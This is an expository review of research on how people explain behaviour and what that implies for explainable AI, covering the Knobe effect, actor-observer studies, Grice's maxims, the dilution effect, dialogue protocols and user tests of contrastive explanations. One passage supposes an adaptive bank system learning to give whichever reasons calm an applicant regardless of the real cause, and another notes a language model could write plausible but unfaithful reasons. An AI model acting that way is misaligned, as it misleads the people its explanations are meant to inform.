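Whether people consider an effect intentional can depend on whether it is harmful or helpful, not only on what the person was trying to do. In a well-known study by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make money. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. When Knobe asked whether the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, 82 per cent of participants said yes. Other participants read the same story with a programme that would help the environment. Only 23 per cent of them said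 that the chairman had helped it intentionally, although he cared just as little about the environment.

One explanation is that moral disapproval distorts people's judgment. Uttich and Lombrozo suggest instead that people learn more about someone's mind from behaviour that breaks a norm, whether or not the norm is moral. In a related example from Hilton, people who hear that Ted admires Paul tend to conclude something about Paul, such as that he is charming, but people who hear that Ted admires a rapist conclude something about Ted. Similarly, a chairman who goes ahead with a programme despite the harm reveals what he is willing to do, but he reveals very little by going ahead with a beneficial one.

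Norms and knowledge also affect judgments about causes. Samland and Waldmann used the story about the professor and the assistant who take the last pens. Participants gave the professor, who was not allowed to take one, a causal rating more than three times as high as the assistant's. When breaking a rule helped a patient recover, the rule-breaker's rating was only slightly higher than the other person's. A follow-up study found that adults, unlike children, also consider whether the rule-breaker knew the rule.

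A robot's route planner resembles the chairman if nobody has told it to avoid flower beds. The robot will drive through one whenever that route scores best. Knobe's percentages can't be applied to robots, because his participants judged a person, but people might likewise think the robot destroyed the flowers on purpose. An explanation that gives only the robot's goal ("to deliver the parcel by six") would not correct this impression. It should also specify whether the planner lacked information about flower beds or had it and gave it no weight. These faults need different repairs, and an owner might judge them quite differently.

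### A textbook finding that failed

In 1972 Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett claimed that people explain their own actions by the situation, while observers explain them by the person's character. For example, a student who hands in an essay late would blame her workload, but her tutor would call her disorganised. Psychologists called the difference "firmly established", textbooks presented it as robust, and the idea spread to other fields, including artificial intelligence.

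In 2006 Malle published a meta-analysis of 173 studies, from 113 articles, that tested whether people tend to explain their own actions by their situation and other people's actions by their character. The average difference was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the method of calculation, and it fell to zero when he corrected for possible publication bias. The predicted difference appeared for bad events, but the opposite appeared for good ones. For decades, other researchers had cited a handful of supportive studies and mostly ignored the many that found no difference.

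The claim had more support in the 20 studies that let people explain events in their own words instead of using rating scales, with an average difference of 0.32. Malle, Knobe and Nelson therefore used free answers to give the claim the best possible chance of being supported. In their six studies, students explained events they remembered, talked to friends and strangers about things that had upset or confused them, and described conflicts with people close to them. Coders classified each explanation both in the traditional way and by Malle's framework. The table gives the average differences, in standard deviations, across these six studies and three more from the same laboratory. Altogether, the data included more than 8,000 explanations from more than 1,300 people.

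| Predicted difference | Average size |
|---|---|
| People give more reasons for their own actions, and observers give more background factors | 0.69 |
| People cite more beliefs for their own actions, and observers cite more desires | 0.40 |
| People leave out "I think" more often than observers leave out "she thinks" | 0.45 |
| People cite the situation, and observers cite the person | 0.03 |
| Observers cite more character traits | 0.09 |

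The first three differences come from Malle's framework and the last two from the traditional claim. Only 5 per cent of all explanations mentioned a stable character trait, while 44 per cent gave the person's reasons and another 23 per cent cited mental states in some other way.

Observers seem able to think of reasons even when they do not give them. In the last study, strangers listened to recordings of people talking about their lives and explained the speakers' actions. They gave an average of 1.04 reasons per action, while the speakers themselves gave 1.79. A second group of strangers, who were told to make the speaker look good, gave 1.81. There were only 29 pairs of participants, and the difference between the two groups of strangers narrowly missed statistical significance.

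These results also warrant some caution, because Malle's group tested its own theory with its own coding scheme, and only on North Americans. But all three differences went in the predicted direction in all six studies, which is much better support than the traditional claim ever had.

A designer who relied on the textbooks would have expected users to attribute a robot's mistakes to its character, and might have programmed it to respond by describing its circumstances. The evidence gives little support for that design. This is also a reason to be cautious about Miller's proposal, since he took his four findings from the same kind of literature. Anyone building one of those findings into a product should first look for a meta-analysis that includes studies with negative results.

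The difference between beliefs and desires could be more useful for explainable AI. Malle and colleagues think strangers cite desires because they can often infer them from general knowledge or from how someone moves, whereas beliefs depend on what that particular person noticed. When people explained what a partner, friend or parent had done during a conflict with them, they cited 0.98 beliefs per action. Strangers who explained the same actions cited 0.60. Users who see a robot carrying a parcel can guess that its goal is to deliver it, but they can't see what its sensors detected, so the robot's explanation should usually include that.

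### "She thinks the key is inside"

A woman is emptying her handbag on her doorstep, and a passer-by asks why. One neighbour answers, "Because the key is inside." Another answers, "Because she thinks the key is inside." Both give the same reason for her action, but the first neighbour also endorses her belief, while the second uses "thinks" to leave open that she may be wrong. English has no such marker for desires, as "to get in" and "because she wants to get in" differ very little.

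People usually leave out verbs such as "thought" when they explain their own actions, because someone looking for a key is thinking about the key, not about her own belief. They include the verb when they have since learned that the belief was wrong, as in "I locked the door because I thought you had left." Observers who had been present when a stranger acted left it out as often as people explaining their own actions did, while those who had only heard about the action tended to include it. This result is based on only 14 observers.

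Including a verb such as "thinks" could matter when people explain an automated decision. If a bank clerk tells an applicant that the system refused her "because you have two recent defaults", the clerk vouches for the defaults. "Because it thinks you have two recent defaults" suggests that the record could be wrong and that she should check it. When a robot explains its own actions, "the door is locked" will sound like a fact and "I think the door is locked" like a guess, so the designer should choose between them based on how reliable the lock sensor is.

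### Whether machines should explain themselves by beliefs and goals

Miller, following Maartje de Graaf and Malle, assumes in his proposal that people will expect machines to explain themselves as people do, who explain deliberate actions by beliefs and desires. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf recommend that robots give reasons for deliberate actions and plain causes for accidents. They add that a robot has to identify the particular goal behind an action, because saying only that it had some goal explains nothing. User tests offer some support for this. In one, *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), participants preferred explanations by purpose to counterfactual ones, whether a person or a machine was driving.

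Miller thinks the film of the moving shapes shows "unequivocally" that people ascribe beliefs and desires to artificial objects. It does show that people readily use these words, but Datteri (2025) points out in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that someone can ascribe a belief to a robot without thinking it really has one. People also don't always describe robots this way. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, participants saw sequences of photographs of the humanoid robot iCub and rated mental and mechanical explanations of its behaviour. They leaned towards the mechanical explanations, although they also chose many mental ones. People may be even less inclined to explain a credit model's output by what the model wanted, because it has no body and does not move.

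One objection is that such explanations credit software with a mind it may not have. Thellman and de Graaf provide evidence that this can mislead people. They showed 155 participants a video in which someone distracts Pepper, another humanoid robot, and moves a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. Nineteen per cent attributed what the robot did next to a belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that this is a mistake because robots cannot reason about what others think. The participants who gave this explanation were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot when negotiating over resources.

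Stuart and Kneer investigated people's willingness to ascribe guilty states of mind to robots, and they raise a second worry, that this willingness could shift blame away from the owners, designers and users. For example, if a robot's explanation reads "I decided to cross the flower bed", its owner may forget to ask who set the penalty for crossing flower beds to zero.

One reply, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that talk of beliefs and desires is justified wherever it predicts behaviour well. Predicting a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits would be hopelessly laborious, and predicting it from the program would still be hard. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position. An observer can then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect one of the top few.

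Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies this to decisions such as whether to grant a loan or bail. Judges and companies explain their decisions by what they believed and wanted, and other people use those reasons to assess whether the decisions were justified. He argues that such an explanation is often good enough for a machine's decision too, even if it leaves out how the machine computed the result, as long as it tracks the machine's behaviour. He accepts that some cases require more.

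Reason explanations are useful only if they match the system's behaviour, and someone has to check that they do. If a bank explains that its model "wants to avoid people with recent defaults", then deleting the defaults from otherwise identical applications should raise the approval rate. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) distinguishes ascribing mental states to a robot from ascribing rationality to it, and reason explanations need both. A user who accepts that a robot wants to deliver her parcel, but does not expect it to pursue that goal sensibly, can't predict much from the goal.

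A simpler reply, for some systems, is that words about goals can summarise what is in the program. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Miller notes that such programs map easily onto everyday psychology, with goals as desires, intermediate states as intentions and the model of the surroundings as beliefs. "It wanted to deliver the parcel by six" then means that the goal given to the planner included delivery by six. "It believed nobody was in" means that its model listed number 12 as empty. An engineer can check whether both statements are true without taking a view on whether the robot has a mind.

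The planner's objective also shows how Malle's categories would apply to software. "It chose this route because it cost less" seems to give a reason, because the planner compared the two costs when it chose. Malle would call it a reason if a person took the bus because it was cheaper. Miller classes the sentence as a background factor, on the grounds that minimising cost is a fixed trait of the program, but the background factor is that somebody built the planner to minimise cost. Separating the two helps with the worry about blame, because the background factor points to the people who set the objective. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes an autonomous vehicle that brakes hard when another vehicle merges, although it could have slowed down smoothly. Its reason might be that it predicted a collision, and the background factor might be that its engineers gave passengers'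 comfort little weight.

A credit model has no stored goal to look up. Its engineers trained it to make few errors on past loans, but the finished model only turns an application into a score. "It wanted to protect the bank" therefore describes the bank's aim in using the model, not a step in the calculation. A language model could easily write that sentence to explain the refusal, and it would sound like a reason. But people can be mistaken even about their own reasons, and the sentence is not evidence of what produced the score.

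## Studies of explanation in conversation

A courier leaves a parcel for number 12 at number 14, and two people ask her why. The customer at number 12 knows he was out, so she tells him the neighbour was at home. Her manager doesn't know the customer was out, so she tells him nobody answered at number 12. Both answers are true, and the courier chooses between them by considering what each person already knows.

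### Finding the cause, then closing a gap

In 1990 Hilton built a model of explanation on this kind of adjustment. The explainer first works out why something happened, then closes a gap in the other person's knowledge. In 1991 he called the second stage "explanation tuning" and illustrated it with newspaper reports on the Challenger disaster. Someone who asks about the shuttle's design should hear about the faulty seals, while someone who asks about the decision to launch should hear about the cold weather, which stiffened the rubber seals. Both answers come from the same account of the accident, so they are equally likely to be true.

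Hilton's experiments show that an explanation can get worse without becoming less believable. In one story, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. Some participants also learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test. They believed as firmly as before that the hammer had broken the watch, but they rated "because the hammer hit it" as less informative, less relevant and a worse explanation. In a routine test, a fault in the glass would be the better explanation. In another story, a factory worker blames his lung cancer on his workplace. When participants learned that he smokes heavily, they did become less convinced that the factory had caused the cancer.

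A cause that doesn't belong in the answer may still need fixing. If someone asks why Challenger exploded on this launch and not on earlier ones, the answer is the cold, but the engineers still have to redesign the seals. A program should therefore record all the causes it finds, even if it shows the user only one.

### Grice's four maxims

Hilton took his rules for the second stage from the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1975 described what people expect of each other in cooperative conversation. A user might ask the arthropod classifier why it labelled an animal a spider rather than a beetle.

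| Maxim | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for | "I can see seven legs and assume that one is hidden." | "It has eight legs," when only seven are visible |
| Quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more | "It has eight legs, and beetles have six." | "Its body is different," or the whole table of features |
| Relation: be relevant | "It has no wings, and beetles have two." | "It has no stinger." (Beetles don't have one either.) |
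| Manner: be clear | "It has eight legs." | "F1 = 8, so class 0 outranks class 1." |

The maxims can conflict. "Something about the booster rocket" was very likely a true explanation of the Challenger disaster, but too vague to be useful. As reporters narrowed it down, their explanation became more informative and also more likely to be wrong. The same trade-off arises in explaining a classifier's output when an animal's legs are known to have mattered but their number is uncertain.

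A listener also needs background knowledge to see why an answer is relevant, and may draw on the wrong knowledge. The press first suggested that the cold had contributed to the explosion by forming ice, which might have struck the shuttle. Reporters dropped that theory and named the cold as a cause again only when attention turned to the seals. A reader who still had the ice in mind would have been right that the cold was a cause but wrong about how. Similarly, an applicant who hears that a bank refused her "because of your address" may think the bank dislikes her neighbourhood, when the model had counted how recently she moved.

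People also break the maxims on purpose. Miller gives the example of a guest who, when asked about the food, replies that it was certainly healthy, and the listener understands that it tasted bad. How much people read into an answer depends on who gives it. David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw gave participants an account of a car accident that presupposed some false details. Participants later recalled these details as facts if the account came from a neutral bystander, but not if it came from the driver. Applicants may be as wary of a bank's explanation as participants were of the driver's. A program that seems neutral could more easily pass on a mistaken assumption, for example by mentioning "your two defaults" to someone who has only one.

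### Adapting the answer to the listener

*Attribution in conversational context* (Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues, 1993) reports the most direct test of Hilton's model. Participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a fight at school. The report described both George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a researcher posing as someone who knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither.

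Participants tended to mention whatever the listener did not already know, whether that was about George or about the circumstances. A second experiment repeated the result and found that people changed their explanation of the same event when they gave it to a listener with different knowledge. Slugoski and colleagues also found that, contrary to some earlier predictions, people who watch closely how they come across to others adjusted their explanations no more than the rest, and if anything less.

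Participants in the experiments could adjust their explanations easily because they were told what the listener knew, but a program has to find this out. EDGE, a system that Alison Cawsey developed in the early 1990s to teach people complex subjects, kept a record of what each user knew and how expert they were. It asked users whether they knew a term, treated requests for clarification as signs that they didn't know something, and inferred from these what else they probably knew. Cawsey tried it on only a few people and did not compare it with a system without such a record. Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris built a similar program that also recorded what effect each statement was meant to have on the user, so that it could try something else if the user misunderstood.

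### Irrelevant facts weaken relevant ones

Saying too much can do harm beyond wasting the listener's time. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 students to predict the grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. They told the students to predict the university average, about 3.0, if they found the information useless. Some students learned only how long Robert studied. Others also read facts such as that his friends thought him honest, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for more than two months. In an earlier test, at least 80 per cent of students had rated each of these facts as worthless for predicting grades.

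Half of the participants expected to explain their answers in a recorded interview afterwards. Each group had 20 students, and the table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0.

| | Study hours only | Study hours and irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers confidential | 0.575 | 0.315 |
| Interview expected | 0.62 | 0.11 |

The irrelevant facts reduced the influence of the study hours by almost half, and by more than four fifths among students who expected an interview. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. Expecting an interview made participants try harder to find meaning in every detail. One decided that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would harm his grades, while another thought his occasional sport showed that he had plenty of energy, which would help them. These students also responded more strongly to additional relevant facts,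 so expecting an interview made them use more information without making them better at judging which of it was useful.

Grice's maxim of relation may explain this. If people assume that a speaker mentions only what matters, they will assume that the tennis matters. In a later study that Miller describes, Philip Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the facts had been picked at random from the person's history, and the dilution effect disappeared. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, also found no dilution when they gave participants reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied.

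Other researchers doubt that conversation is the cause. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed Igou and Bless's data and found at most weak support for this explanation. Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, used a court case so that the facts would not seem to come from the experimenter. After a witness reported that the defendant had threatened the victim, participants' belief in his guilt rose by about 7 points out of 100. When a second witness added that the defendant took long strides and wore bright colours, it fell by about 1 point instead. But the second witness was also unreliable, and in a follow-up study the witnesses' reliability affected whether dilution occurred. Jurors may also assume that a court hears testimony for a reason, so a courtroom doesn't remove the expectation of relevance.

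Two other explanations of the dilution effect don't involve conversation. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that irrelevant details change how well someone fits a type. A detail that suits the popular image of a lazy student could make a prediction of bad grades more extreme. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found the effect in five experiments but attribute it to errors in how people handle missing evidence. If they are right, people go wrong when they see one fact alone, not when they read the longer description.

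The dispute over what causes dilution matters for XAI displays that list dozens of feature scores. Suppose a bank shows an applicant that her defaults added 0.3 to her risk and her low income added 0.2, followed by thirty features with scores close to zero, such as the make of her phone. Dilution would lead her to underrate the defaults. If the cause is conversational, it may help to tell her that the program lists every feature whether or not it mattered, much as Tetlock told his participants that the facts were random. If the cause is something else, the bank may have to remove the small scores. The students who expected an interview were more susceptible to dilution, so a loan officer who has to defend the decision to a supervisor could be more susceptible than the applicant.

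These predictions go beyond the experiments, which gave no numerical score for Robert's tennis. An applicant who sees a score of 0.001 for her phone can tell that it hardly counted, and this may be enough to stop her from giving it weight. Leaving out small scores can also hide their combined effect. Ten features that each add 0.01 together add 0.1, as much as a stable job took off in the earlier example. A reasonable compromise is to show the few largest scores and a single total for the rest.

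### Explanations that defend a claim

Hilton's model assumes that the listener accepts what the explainer says. Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar studied explanations in conversation and found, according to Miller, that most of the statements in them were used to back up a claim. One of their examples is "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This explains why the water is hot if the listener has just burnt a finger, but it is an argument that there is hot water if the listener doubts there is any.

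The same confusion can arise with a classifier. "It's a spider because it has eight legs" explains the program's output, since the leg count helped cause it, but it also sounds like an argument that the animal is a spider. If the program miscounted the legs, the explanation of the output is still correct but the argument fails. A user who doesn't separate the two may trust a wrong label more after reading why the program chose it. In Miller's dialogue, ExplAgent helps prevent this by highlighting the legs it counted, so the user can check the count.

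*A New Dialectical Theory of Explanation*, by the philosopher Douglas Walton, sets out rules for explanatory conversations, which have an opening, an exploration and a closing stage. In the closing stage, Walton is mainly concerned with how the explainer can tell that the explanation has worked. Asking the explainee to repeat the explanation is not enough, because people can repeat what they don't understand. Walton therefore has the explainer ask new questions that the explainee can answer only by applying what they have learned.

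The classifier could tell a user that an animal is a spider rather than a beetle because it has eight legs, then ask what the user would call an eight-legged animal that otherwise looks like a beetle. A user who has turned the explanation into a general rule will say "spider", but the correct answer is "unknown", because such an animal matches no row of the table. Walton also lets the explainer stop for practical reasons, since a user who kept failing or kept asking could otherwise prolong the conversation forever. Abdallah Arioua and Madalina Croitoru later turned his rules into a formal system that records what each side has committed itself to and what it has understood, which prevents the two from arguing in circles.

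### A protocol drawn from transcripts

Walton worked out his rules by reasoning about how a conversation should go. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, started from transcripts instead. They labelled each piece of text by hand with one of 17 codes, such as "why question", "explanation" or "counter argument", grouped the codes, and worked out which moves followed which. Their 398 explanation dialogues came from these sources:

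| Source | Transcripts | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Press interviews, same journalist asking | 2 | 88 |
| Press interviews, same person answering | 3 | 30 |
| Chatbot conversations, chatbot explaining | 4 | 68 |
| Chatbot conversations, person explaining | 1 | 17 |
| Question-and-answer sessions on Reddit | 5 | 50 |
| Supreme Court hearings | 5 | 145 |

The resulting protocol works as follows:

1. The explainee asks a question, or the explainer offers an explanation without being asked.
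2. The explainer answers a question with an explanation, or first asks what the explainee means.
3. The explainee acknowledges the explanation, asks a follow-up question or disputes it. A follow-up question leads to a further explanation, and this step can repeat many times.
4. A dispute starts an argument inside the explanation. The other side can accept the objection, counter it or explain further. When the argument ends, the explanation resumes or the whole dialogue ends.
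5. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 players of *Ticket to Ride*, a computer game about building railway routes. A software assistant predicted the opponent's plans partly from eye-tracking data, and a hidden researcher put its predictions into words, following the protocol. In one dialogue, the assistant gave its reasons for expecting a route to Houston, the player objected that the opponent was heading for El Paso, and the assistant agreed. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. The other five did not because dialogue moves overlapped, for example when a player asked a question and started an argument without waiting for the answer.

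The 95 per cent fit is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the researcher always kept to the protocol and ended any dialogue in which the player made a move it did not allow. Only the players could depart from it. A good fit also does not show that the players understood the assistant's predictions any better. The transcripts are a narrow base, since there were only 20 and more than a third of the dialogues came from court hearings, where people argue professionally. None of the sources closely resembles a conversation in which an applicant asks a bank why it refused her.

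In the transcripts, dialogues of every type tended to include several "what" questions, although the theories behind Miller's proposal are mostly about "why". Arguments were common when people talked to each other, except on Reddit, but almost absent when they talked to chatbots. That may be because the chatbots of the time could barely sustain an argument, and the finding may no longer hold.

The protocol also lacks Walton's test questions, because people in the transcripts only signalled that they had understood. But the experiments on zips and flush toilets found that people overestimate how well they understand things. A program that copied ordinary conversation would accept "I see" and move on, so Walton's invented rules are a better guide for designers here than the transcripts. Transcripts of lessons might have produced a different protocol, because teachers do ask test questions.

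### Explanations that two people build together

In the experiments on George's assault, the explainer knew from the start what the listener didn't know. Often neither person knows this until they have talked for a while. *Explanation as a social practice* criticises XAI research for treating the explainee as passive, taking a narrow view of the social process, and assessing understanding too crudely. It proposes instead that explainer and explainee "co-construct" understanding. Each shapes what the other does next, and wider social expectations influence how they do this.

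An entomologist might ask why the classifier called an animal a spider. When it starts to explain the leg count, she interrupts to say that she knows how many legs spiders have and is worried about specimens that have lost one. The classifier then needs to explain how it handles an animal with seven legs. Her interruption changes both the subject of the explanation and its level of detail, and the classifier could not have predicted it from a record of her expertise.

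*Toward a More Social Approach to AI Research*, from the German research centre TRR 318, applies this idea to machines. It defines social explainable AI as systems that adapt to users during the interaction and develop a satisfactory explanation together with them. The definition comes from *Social explainable AI* (Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, 2026), a book that grew out of a 2023 meeting in Japan. The book organises the subject around three features of human explanations: they follow familiar patterns with recognisable roles, they develop incrementally as each partner builds on what the other has contributed, and they combine several channels, such as speech, gesture and pictures.

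A system built on this model could give part of an explanation, track the user's gaze and head movements, and decide whether to continue, rephrase or stop. Rohlfing and colleagues treat the ambiguity of such signals as a separate problem. A user who looks away from the screen may be confused or thinking about what she has just heard. Walton's method of asking her a question would then be more reliable than watching her face.

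They also discuss whether adaptive explanations make manipulation easier. A bank's system that detects which reasons calm an angry applicant could learn to give those reasons regardless of why the bank refused her. A system that adapts its explanations should therefore choose only among causes it has already established. Hilton's two stages keep the listener's wishes from influencing the diagnosis in this way.

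Social explainable AI is still mainly a research programme. The book draws on a large literature about how people explain things to each other, but only tests with users can show whether machines should do the same. Its editors agree with Miller about the problem. In Umeå University's *Umeå researchers take the lead in developing more understandable AI systems* (2026), Kary Främling says that current explanations are still aimed mainly at experts. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg made a similar complaint nine years earlier.

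### When no conversation is needed

Many explanations work well without dialogue. A driver can look up a warning light in the car's manual, and a chart can show at a glance which feature mattered most. Miller himself expects people to need less explanation as they get to know a system, and warns that explaining every decision could become a distraction.

In response to the preference for pictures, Miller argues that Grice's maxims apply to them too. An image that highlights the animal's eight legs gives the user what she needs, but one that highlights the whole animal is as uninformative as saying "its body is different". Pictures can also be part of an exchange. A user might click on a leg to ask about it, and the program could show similar legs from its training data.

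This is a good argument for applying the maxims to every explanation, but it doesn't show that every explanation has to be interactive. A designer who knows what people will ask can prepare a relevant answer in advance. Almost everyone who is refused a bank loan wants to know why, so one well-chosen answer may be enough for most of them. One answer would not have been enough for ExplAgent's user, who thought of her question about the octopus only after the program had explained how it recognised spiders.

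## User tests of contrastive, counterfactual and shortened explanations

If an AI system's explanations are modelled on how people explain things, users might like the explanations, trust the system more, understand it better or make better decisions. Tests often find one of these effects without the others.

Researchers measure liking and trust mostly with rating scales. They measure understanding by asking people to predict what the system will do in new cases. They judge decisions by counting correct answers, preferably with a separate count for cases in which the AI is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that 20 studies, about 90 per cent of its sample, had people decide alone, then see the AI's advice and revise their answer if they wished. Without that first answer, researchers can't distinguish people who followed the advice from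 people who would have chosen the same option anyway.

### Answering a likely mistake

AI systems usually explain a recommendation by listing the points in its favour. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, call this a unilateral explanation. They suspected that people learn little from it because it does not address why a user would have chosen something else. Their system therefore predicts the wrong answer the user is likely to give, uses it as the foil and explains why the recommendation is better.

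They tested it on a task in which people choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, gets little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor and group activities. The system works in four steps:

1. It scores every exercise by how well its intensity, benefits and setting suit Natalie, using weights learned from an expert's choices. It recommends the exercise with the highest score, pilates.
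2. It scores the exercises again, with weights learned from choices that laypeople made without help. The best one other than pilates is resistance training, which becomes the foil.
3. It returns to the expert's weights and subtracts the foil's score from the recommendation's on each dimension. A positive difference counts in favour of pilates, and a negative one in favour of resistance training.
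4. A language model, GPT-4, turns the differences into a short text.

According to the text, although resistance training may build more muscle, pilates does more for flexibility. The unilateral explanation also covers the intensity of pilates, its effect on muscles and Natalie's liking for indoor and group activities.

The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. Each participant chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 people with the help their group received, and then for another five without help. The last five choices measured what participants had learned. The simulated AI recommended the right exercise about 71 per cent of the time, whereas people without help had chosen it about 30 per cent of the time in earlier trials. The table gives averages adjusted for how well participants did at the start.

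| Group | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the user's own answer, given first | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

The group with the predicted foil learned significantly more than the unilateral group, although the difference was less than half a question out of five. Participants whose own answer served as the foil did not learn significantly more than the unilateral group, even though the system did not have to guess what they were thinking. They also felt less competent and less free in their choices than the group with the predicted foil, perhaps because the system kept correcting decisions they had already made.

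It is less clear that the benefit came from predicting the mistake. The group given random foils also received contrastive explanations but learned barely more than the unilateral group, which suggests that the foil has to be a good one. But the difference between predicted and random foils could be due to chance (p = .09). The random foils in this task were also not very bad, because a random exercise usually met some of the fictional person's needs. Buçinca and colleagues also excluded people who answered almost at random, but apparently only from the groups with AI help, which makes the comparison with the no-AI group less reliable.

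Contrastive explanations did not improve people's decisions with the AI's help. Accuracy was 56 per cent with the predicted foil, 57 per cent with the user's own answer as the foil and 58 per cent with unilateral explanations. Contrast did not reduce overreliance either. When the AI was wrong, participants who had its help chose the right exercise 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those who did not. In these cases the explanation always compared two wrong answers, because the predicted foil was wrong too. In a real system, the user's likely answer will sometimes be correct when the AI is wrong, and the explanation would then give her reasons to abandon it.

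How competent participants felt was unrelated to how much they learned. Those who felt closer to the AI, on a scale that included trust, made more accurate decisions overall but also followed more wrong advice. Learning also depended partly on the person. With the predicted foil, people who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking got 52 per cent right afterwards, compared with 42 per cent for those who scored low. The study took place in a single session, so how long the learning lasts is unknown.

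### An algorithm for goal-driven agents

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) applies contrastive explanation to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that act on goals. Such an agent stores beliefs about its surroundings and a tree of goals. Each goal branches into either steps to complete or alternatives to choose between. The agent's explanations cite its beliefs, goals and preferences.

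In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, using its own staff card or a colleague's. It can also get better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. The algorithm returns six factors when someone asks why the agent fetched its own card, but only two when they ask why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's.

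| Factor | Part of the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|
| It wanted coffee from the kitchen | no |
| A staff card was available | no |
| Ann was not in her office | no |
| It preferred the kitchen to the shop | no |
| It had its own card | yes |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | yes |

The algorithm finds both actions in the tree and the point where their branches separate. It drops the goals and conditions above that point, much as Lipton's Difference Condition would, because they apply equally to both actions and can't explain the choice between them. It keeps the factors that decided the choice at or below that point. It also drops the conditions that made earlier actions possible. Winikoff justifies this with Grice's maxims, since someone who asks about this action presumably found the earlier ones unsurprising. If the user names no foil, the algorithm considers every action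 the agent could have taken instead and keeps any factor relevant to at least one of them.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. The typical contrastive explanation hardly grew once the full one had more than about ten factors. Even a large program could therefore give a short explanation if the foil is known.

He then tested the explanations on people recruited online. He discarded 30 of the 161 responses for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104. Participants read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations, and a third received none. The table gives the median trust in each system, on a scale from 1 to 5.

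| System | Contrastive | None | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 |

One passage of the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but the order of the groups is the same either way. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both systems, but neither kind differed significantly from giving no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce trust.

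When Winikoff showed participants both versions at the end, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in another two, with no clear preference in the rest. The groups gave their explanations similar ratings for quality and level of detail. People given contrastive explanations thought they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios, which could easily be chance, and Winikoff did not test whether they actually did. Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so the higher trust was deserved, but the same explanations might raise trust in a faulty robot just as much.

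Winikoff suggests that a wrong foil may account for some of the split in preferences. In one pancake scenario, the foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, so the contrastive explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment would have needed that fact. This is plausible, but he thought of it after seeing the results and did not ask participants what they had expected the robot to do. In the exercise experiment, people felt no worse about the task with random foils than with predicted ones. Winikoff proposes letting users state the foil themselves. This differs from the design that Buçinca's participants disliked, in which they had to commit to an answer before getting any help.

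### Liking counterfactuals and predicting the system

A loan applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation what to change, without necessarily learning how the system works. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested this with SafeLimit, a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they have eaten.

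The 127 participants first judged 40 cases and learned the app's answer to each. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. A second group read a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The third group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without explanations or feedback. The table gives average accuracy across both parts and the summed ratings for satisfaction and trust.

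| Explanation | Agreed with the app | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

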